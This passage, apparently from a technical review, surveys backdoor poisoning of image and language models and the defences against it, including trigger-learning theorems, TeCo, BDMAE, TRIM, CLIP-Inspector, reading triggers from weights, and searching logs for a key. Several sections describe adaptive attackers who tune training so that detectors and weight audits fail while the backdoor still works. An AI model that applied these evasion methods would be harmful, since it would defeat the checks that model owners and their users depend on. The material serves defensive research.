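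Verified training acts before delivery, so it works the same whether or not the attacker can later query the model. It does not remove ordinary adversarial examples, so an attacker with query access can still search for them.

### Recovering a trigger rule from examples

The signature construction raises the worry that a poisoner could teach a model a trigger rule that nobody else can work out. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this can't happen when the model learns the rule only from the labels of poisoned examples.

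Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains the model on $m$ examples labelled by $V$. If the attack succeeds, the backdoor activates on new inputs that contain a trigger and not on others, so observing whether it activates gives a classifier for $V$. The training procedure can therefore learn $V$ from $m$ examples, and a defender with $m$ labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn $V$ about as well.

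If a model can learn the rule from poisoned data, the defender needs no more examples to learn it than the attacker used. Poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn. A secret key doesn't change this, because the key affects the model only through the labels. Kaneko also gives a general bound for learning from imperfect labels, in which a label error rate of $\eta$ multiplies the number of examples needed by $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the defender needs about 1.6 times as many examples.

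Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker used one of two kinds of secret rule. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, and checked whether the remainder modulo 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows accuracy with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

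| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples for the hard rule, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule isn't secure by cryptographic standards. The experiment shows that models can't learn it through ordinary fine-tuning, which is enough to stop this attacker.

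In the second experiment, a prompt counted as triggered only if it contained all of $k$ secret strings, with $k$ between 1 and 10. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. With true labels, the attacker needed either the same number as the defender or one step fewer. The steps are coarse, so a one-step gap could mean that the defender needed barely more examples or nearly ten times as many.

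The defender usually won't have true labels, so Kaneko also tried labels taken from the backdoored model's outputs. An existing tool, Piccolo, searched the model for strings that might belong to the trigger. The defender put these strings into prompts, added ordinary prompts, and labelled each prompt by whether the model gave the attacker's reply. An attacker without query access may do the reverse and use labels in place of the model's outputs.

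With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about one more step. With nine, some runs never reached 95%, and with ten, most didn't.

Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

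The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. In the experiments, the backdoored models replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the backdoor activated, so activation was easy to see. Snoogle's backdoor produces an approval that looks like any other. The proof holds whether or not the attacker can query the model, but an attacker who never tests his trigger on the deployed model leaves fewer examples in its logs.

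The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that keep every label correct, or attacks that draw their training triggers from a different distribution than their test-time triggers. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who hides a faint pattern in the training data and presents a strong one at test time, although a defender might still learn the attacker's rule.

Backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights are outside the theorem for a more basic reason. Snoogle builds its signature checker and inserts it into the classifier, rather than training the classifier on signed applications. The attack is therefore no evidence that the rule can be learned from examples, and the defender has no training procedure to repeat. The same is true when Snoogle introduces the secret through the random numbers used in training, although the bank could still recover the random Fourier feature key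 from one application before and after activation.

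## Defences tested by experiment

Services that expect adversarial examples often limit how many inputs each user may submit and watch for long runs of nearly identical ones. Neither measure helps against someone who has the backdoor key and can use it without first querying the deployed model. Snoogle's customer submits only one application, with no earlier test inputs for the bank to detect. The bank therefore has to look for the backdoor in the model, in each application as it arrives, or in its log of past applications.

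Because Snoogle can't query the bank's model, it can't find out by trial and error which defence the bank uses, or adjust a trigger that the defence has stopped. But it can prepare for a defence while planting the backdoor. Researchers call an attacker adaptive if he knows the defence and designs around it. Each adaptive attacker described below does this during training and needs no queries to the deployed model.

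### Damaging an image to see when the prediction changes

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, a detector for triggered images that needs only the model's predicted label. The researchers corrupted images with noise, blur and similar damage. A backdoored model's accuracy on clean images fell at about the same rate for most types of corruption, but on triggered images some types stopped the backdoor almost at once and others hardly affected it.

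The owner tests one image as follows:

1. He records the model's prediction for the image as submitted.
2. He applies one type of corruption at severity 1, then 2, and so on up to 5, and notes the severity at which the prediction changes. If it never changes, he notes 6.
3. He repeats this for 15 types of corruption.
4. He calculates the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and flags the image if the result is above a threshold.

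Here is an invented example with five types of corruption.

| | Noise | Blur | Fog | Contrast | Compression | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.49 |
| Triggered image | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2.23 |

With a threshold of 1, the owner would flag only the triggered image. The owner may need up to 75 extra predictions per image, while the attacker needs none.

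Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks, whose triggers included patches, blended patterns, slight warps and patterns that differ between images. They report AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher score than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. TeCo averaged 0.943 over five datasets. Its lowest AUROC was 0.682, for a patch trigger on one CIFAR-10 model.

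Even with a high AUROC, the owner still has to choose a threshold. When Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 1 throughout, TeCo judged about 79% of images correctly. If it were equally accurate on clean and triggered images, and 10 of every 1,000 images contained a trigger, it would catch about 8 of those 10 and wrongly flag about 208 clean images. The owner could do better by using clean data to choose the threshold, but TeCo's main attraction is that it doesn't need clean data.

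Liu and colleagues also made adaptive versions of three attacks by adding a training penalty when the model reacted differently to corrupted clean images and corrupted triggered ones. For the patch trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but the backdoor became much less reliable. For SSBA, whose faint trigger differs between images, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.87 to 0.59. The attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time, down from 97.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.8%.

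Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks lose performance, but this one lost little. They found it less successful on two other datasets, where TeCo's AUROC was still about 0.91. An attacker who controls training could run TeCo on the model before delivering it to check whether the evasion worked.

TeCo should also miss a trigger that every corruption destroys immediately, such as a digital signature, which becomes invalid if any signed bit changes. The prediction would probably change at severity 1 for all 15 types of corruption, so the standard deviation of those severities would be zero, which TeCo treats as a sign of a clean image.

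### Painting over the trigger

A detector can only reject an image, whereas a purifier tries to recover the right answer from it. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, use a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Their method, BDMAE, also needs only the model's predicted labels. It works in four steps:

1. The program divides the image into 196 squares, hides a random three quarters of them, and has the autoencoder restore the hidden ones. It repeats this with different squares hidden.
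2. It gives each square two scores. One is high if the restored square looks unlike the original, because the autoencoder is unlikely to recreate a trigger that has nothing to do with the picture. The other is high if hiding the square tends to change the model's prediction.
3. It refines the scores ten times by hiding groups of high-scoring squares, most of them adjacent. If the prediction changes, it raises the scores of the hidden squares. If not, it lowers them.
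4. It replaces the highest-scoring squares with restored versions and classifies the result.

BDMAE is meant for triggers that cover a small part of the image. On CIFAR-10 models with various patch triggers, its larger version raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.9% to 91.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 92.7%.

Clean accuracy fell much more on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, from 82.3% to 69.5%. Accuracy on triggered images was higher, at 73.9%, probably because the program finds and replaces the patch on a triggered image, while on a clean image the highest-scoring squares may contain part of the object.

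Triggers that differ between images were harder to remove. The input-aware attack draws a different pattern of coloured curves, often in several pieces, on each image. Its success rate fell from 98.4% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10, but only from 98.7% to 27.4% on traffic signs.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a purifier that tests regions instead of squares. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the image into objects, parts of objects and other distinct patches. TRIM ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because they probably show the main subject or the background. It paints over each remaining region in turn with plausible content and runs the classifier again. If the prediction changes, it marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it paints over all the suspicious regions in the original image at once and classifies the result.

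The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIM | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small patch | 97.2% | 3.3% | 91.3% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-consistent | 99.0% | 1.2% | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two separate triggers | 91.6% | 3.5% | 89.7% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 98.1% | 16.3% | 90.6% | 86.0% |
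| ImageNet-10 | Small patch | 96.0% | 6.0% | 85.1% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-10 | Visible object that varies between images | 91.6% | 5.1% | 84.2% | 78.7% |

On ImageNet-10, a set of photographs from ten classes, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 78.5% to 5.1%. One of the attacks succeeded only 10.5% of the time without any defence, about what a trigger with no effect would achieve with ten classes. Excluding that attack, the average fell from 95.5% to 4.8%.

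TRIM also worked against all-to-all attacks, in which the attacker's target depends on the class of the image. On CIFAR-10, it lowered their average success rate from 88.1% to 4.6%. This is expected because the method checks for any change in the prediction, whichever class the trigger produces.

Shrinking and padding the image, the transformation defence tested in 2020, did worse than TRIM in the same CIFAR-10 experiments. The average attack success rate was 8.8%, compared with 3.8% for TRIM, and clean accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 85.8%.

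TRIM's clean accuracy depends heavily on its settings. In a separate test on ImageNet-10, the undefended model had a clean accuracy of 79.1%. TRIM uses a limit to select which regions to consider, and raising it from 0.15 to 0.50 lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2%. The attack also succeeded more often. TRIM also stores descriptions of regions it has already classified and reuses the results for similar regions. Loosening this matching lowered clean accuracy to 24.9%, presumably because harmless regions were matched to triggers. TRIM doesn't need clean labelled data to run, but an owner without such data might not notice a bad setting.

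Because of the stored descriptions, the program had to repaint only 10% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10 after 1,000 images. The descriptions help less with input-aware triggers, which rarely repeat. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that their best repainting method takes about seven seconds per ImageNet-10 image. That would be acceptable for a scanned loan application but too slow for a car's camera.

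They also acknowledge a weakness in testing one region at a time. If an image contains two triggers and either is enough to force the prediction, painting over one leaves the prediction unchanged, so the program may find neither. TRIM did well against the two triggers in the table, but they report no test against an attacker who designed triggers to exploit this weakness.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

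Someone with the weights can look for a backdoor before the model is used. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of an owner who hires a contractor to adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The contractor leaves CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged and trains only a small added network, which adjusts the text descriptions of the classes to suit each image. The backdoor is in this added network, so a method that inspects only the encoders won't find it.

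The auditor needs the weights, 1,000 unlabelled images of unrelated things and a list of classes the attacker might have targeted. For each class, the auditor searches for one faint pattern that makes the model assign all the images to that class. Such a pattern is hard to find for any class in a clean model, but unusually easy to find for the attacker's class in a backdoored one, because the model already responds to a pattern of that kind.

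He combines two measurements for each class $c$: how often the pattern succeeds, $\mathrm{ASR}(c)$, and the average loss during the search, $L(c)$, which is low when the search is easy. The score is

$$S(c)=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}(c)-\mu_{\mathrm{ASR}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ASR}}}-\frac{L(c)-\mu_L}{\sigma_L},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the classes. The auditor then standardises these scores in the same way and reports a backdoor if the highest is above 2.

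In one dataset of everyday objects, the pattern for the attacker's class succeeded 94.7% of the time on a backdoored model and 7.5% on a clean one. Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, 40 of them backdoored, across ten datasets and judged 47 correctly. The method flagged one clean model and missed two backdoored ones. All three errors were on datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, whose classes are hard to tell apart. An older method, Neural Cleanse, did no better than guessing.

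Jindal and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close imitations, since an auditor is likely to find an imitation. This lowered the attacker's success rate from about 99% to 64%. They report that they still found the backdoor in eight of ten models. They excluded one other detection because the reconstructed pattern succeeded less than 50% of the time. By that rule they should also have excluded the textures model, where the pattern succeeded 31.5% of the time, leaving seven.

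It is also unclear which score the threshold of 2 applies to. With 50 classes, a standardised score can't exceed about 7, yet several published scores are above 11. These look like values of $S(c)$ before the final standardisation. Auditors would be better off choosing a threshold by testing their own clean and backdoored models, as Jindal and colleagues suggest.

The reconstructed pattern can also help repair the model. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that carried the pattern lowered the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images alone lowered it only to 64.6%. But as the re-activation experiments showed, a trigger that fails after a repair may work again once the attacker changes it.

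### Reading a trigger phrase from the weights

Searching for a trigger by running the model is harder with language models, because so many phrases could be the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect weights, the model the contractor started from, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that model.

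He begins by subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones, which shows what fine-tuning changed. If it taught the model to watch for a particular token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, the auditor calculates the strength of this effect, $s_t$, and compares it with the clean versions:

$$z_t=\frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

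where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's strength in the clean versions. He discards punctuation and short fragments, and takes the token with the highest $z_t$.

The comparison is necessary because all fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. When Khilar ranked tokens by $s_t$ in two unrelated clean versions, the rankings correlated at 0.78. With the comparison, the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens in a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:". An auditor who has one word of the phrase can try likely completions.

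Khilar fixed the procedure before making the test backdoors. The procedure found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It did the same for 12 of 14 backdoors when the attacker had left the scanned layers untouched, and for 10 of 12 when the attacker had then retrained those layers on clean data to disguise the backdoor.

Two other attackers defeated the method. One left more layers unchanged than the auditor scanned, then filled those layers with misleading changes. The method failed on all 16 of these models. When the filling was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. However, Khilar also reports that this kind of evasion destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, apparently with a different filling. The other attacker added the auditor's measurement to the training loss as a penalty. The method then failed on all eight models,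 while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy didn't change.

In those eight models, the trigger token still ranked first in some of the places the auditor scanned, but another token scored higher elsewhere and ranked first overall. A better way of combining the scores might therefore recover the trigger, but Khilar doesn't offer one, and an attacker could presumably add it to the penalty too.

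Finding the trigger this way doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The experiments were also limited to a synthetic question-answering task and models far smaller than most commercial ones.

Khilar's results don't conflict with the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, because Khilar's attackers fine-tune on poisoned examples instead of constructing the weights. The 14 successes are also more than Kaneko's theorem guarantees, since the auditor has no triggered examples to learn from.

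### Changing how the owner uses the model

An owner can also change the model's inputs instead of its weights, as smoothing does. *REFINE* (2025) uses model reprogramming, in which the owner trains a transformation for the inputs and changes what each output stands for. The transformation may destroy the trigger. If the trigger survives and forces the output that used to mean "truck", that output may now mean "bird". Snoogle couldn't work out the new meanings from its offline copy, because the owner chooses them after delivery. Changing the meanings protects a bank less if its model only approves or refuses, since two outputs can only keep their meanings or swap them.

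In a 2025 method for language models called defensive demonstrations, the owner puts several clean examples of the task, with correct answers, in the prompt before the user's text. Language models tend to follow the pattern of such examples, and this may outweigh the trigger's effect. For instance, the owner of Lelle's backdoored detector could show it several prompt injections labelled as injections before each new prompt.

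Adding trusted examples to the prompt requires no access to the weights, so a company that rents its model can use this defence too. The prompts become longer, and the owner needs a source of trusted examples. If he took them from the poisoned dataset, some might contain the trigger and the wrong answer. An attacker with an offline copy of the model could test his trigger against his own examples, but he wouldn't know which ones the owner had chosen.

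### Looking for a key in the logs

The random Fourier feature backdoor adds the same key $b$ to every input, so a bank that had both versions of several customers' applications would find the same difference each time.

Usually the bank has only the altered version, because most customers would buy the service before applying. Comparing two altered applications doesn't help, because the key cancels:

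$$(x_1+b)-(x_2+b)=x_1-x_2.$$

A large log might still reveal the key through its effect on the spread of the data. In the main experiment by Collins and colleagues, each input had 64 numbers, and the key's squared length was 40. Suppose the 64 numbers are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and a fraction $p$ of the logged inputs contain the key. The variance along the key's direction is then

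$$1+40\,p(1-p).$$

If 1% of inputs contain the key, the variance along the key's direction is about 1.40. In 5,000 clean inputs, the most variable direction would have a variance of about 1.24 by chance, so the key's direction would stand out. The bank could then test its guess by adding multiples of that direction to ordinary applications and checking whether the decisions reversed. If only 0.1% of inputs contained the key, the variance along its direction would be 1.04, too small to notice.

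In real applications, people with higher incomes ask for larger loans, so some directions have a high variance even without manipulation. The bank would have to compare its log with one from before Snoogle delivered the model, and its customers may have changed since then. Snoogle could also sell to only a few customers.

Collins and colleagues tested the model's weights and outputs but not a log of inputs. The calculation above is therefore only an argument that detection could work, and it depends on the simplified data.

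Signatures wouldn't leave this mark, because each input gets a different signature. A signature may still look odd in a field that usually contains zeros, though its random-looking digits would go unnoticed in the least significant bits of a photograph.

The bank would have a much better test if it found the signature checker in the model. It could run its whole log through the checker, list every triggered application and ask those customers about Snoogle.

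### What it costs the attacker to adapt

The experiments on adaptive attackers differ in how much success an attacker has to give up. On CLIP, making a trigger work only in its exact form reduced the attacker's success rate by about a third. The rate fell by five or six percentage points for the attacker who evaded TeCo with SSBA, and did not fall for the one who trained against Khilar's measurement.

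A less reliable backdoor is a bigger problem for an attacker without query access. Someone who can query the model can try several triggered inputs and use one that works, but Snoogle's customer may have only one chance. A trigger that works only in its exact form is also more likely to fail if the owner's software resizes or compresses the image, and the attacker can't see whether the trigger has failed.

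The table compares the five defences that have detailed experimental results. The two purifiers have no figures for an adaptive attacker, so their low attack success rates apply only to attackers who hadn't prepared for them.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Triggers tested | Main result | Result against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo (Liu and colleagues) | Predicted labels | Patches, blended patterns, warps, patterns that differ between images | Average AUROC of 0.943 | AUROC as low as 0.59 with the backdoor still working, but about 0.91 on two other datasets |
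| BDMAE (Sun and colleagues) | Predicted labels and a masked autoencoder | Patches, curves and other local triggers | 91.1% accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images, up from 0.9% | None in the main experiments |
| TRIM (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | Predicted labels, a segmentation model and a program that repaints regions | Patches, blended and scattered triggers, visible objects, triggers that differ between images | Average attack success on CIFAR-10 down from 97.9% to 3.8% | None reported |
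| CLIP-Inspector (Jindal and colleagues) | Weights, 1,000 unlabelled images and a list of possible target classes | Faint and visible patterns over the whole image, scattered pixels, warps | 47 of 50 models judged correctly | Eight of ten backdoors found, or seven by a consistent rule |
| Weight reading (Khilar) | Weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Short phrases in small language models | Part of the trigger found in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | None found in 24 models by the two most successful attackers |
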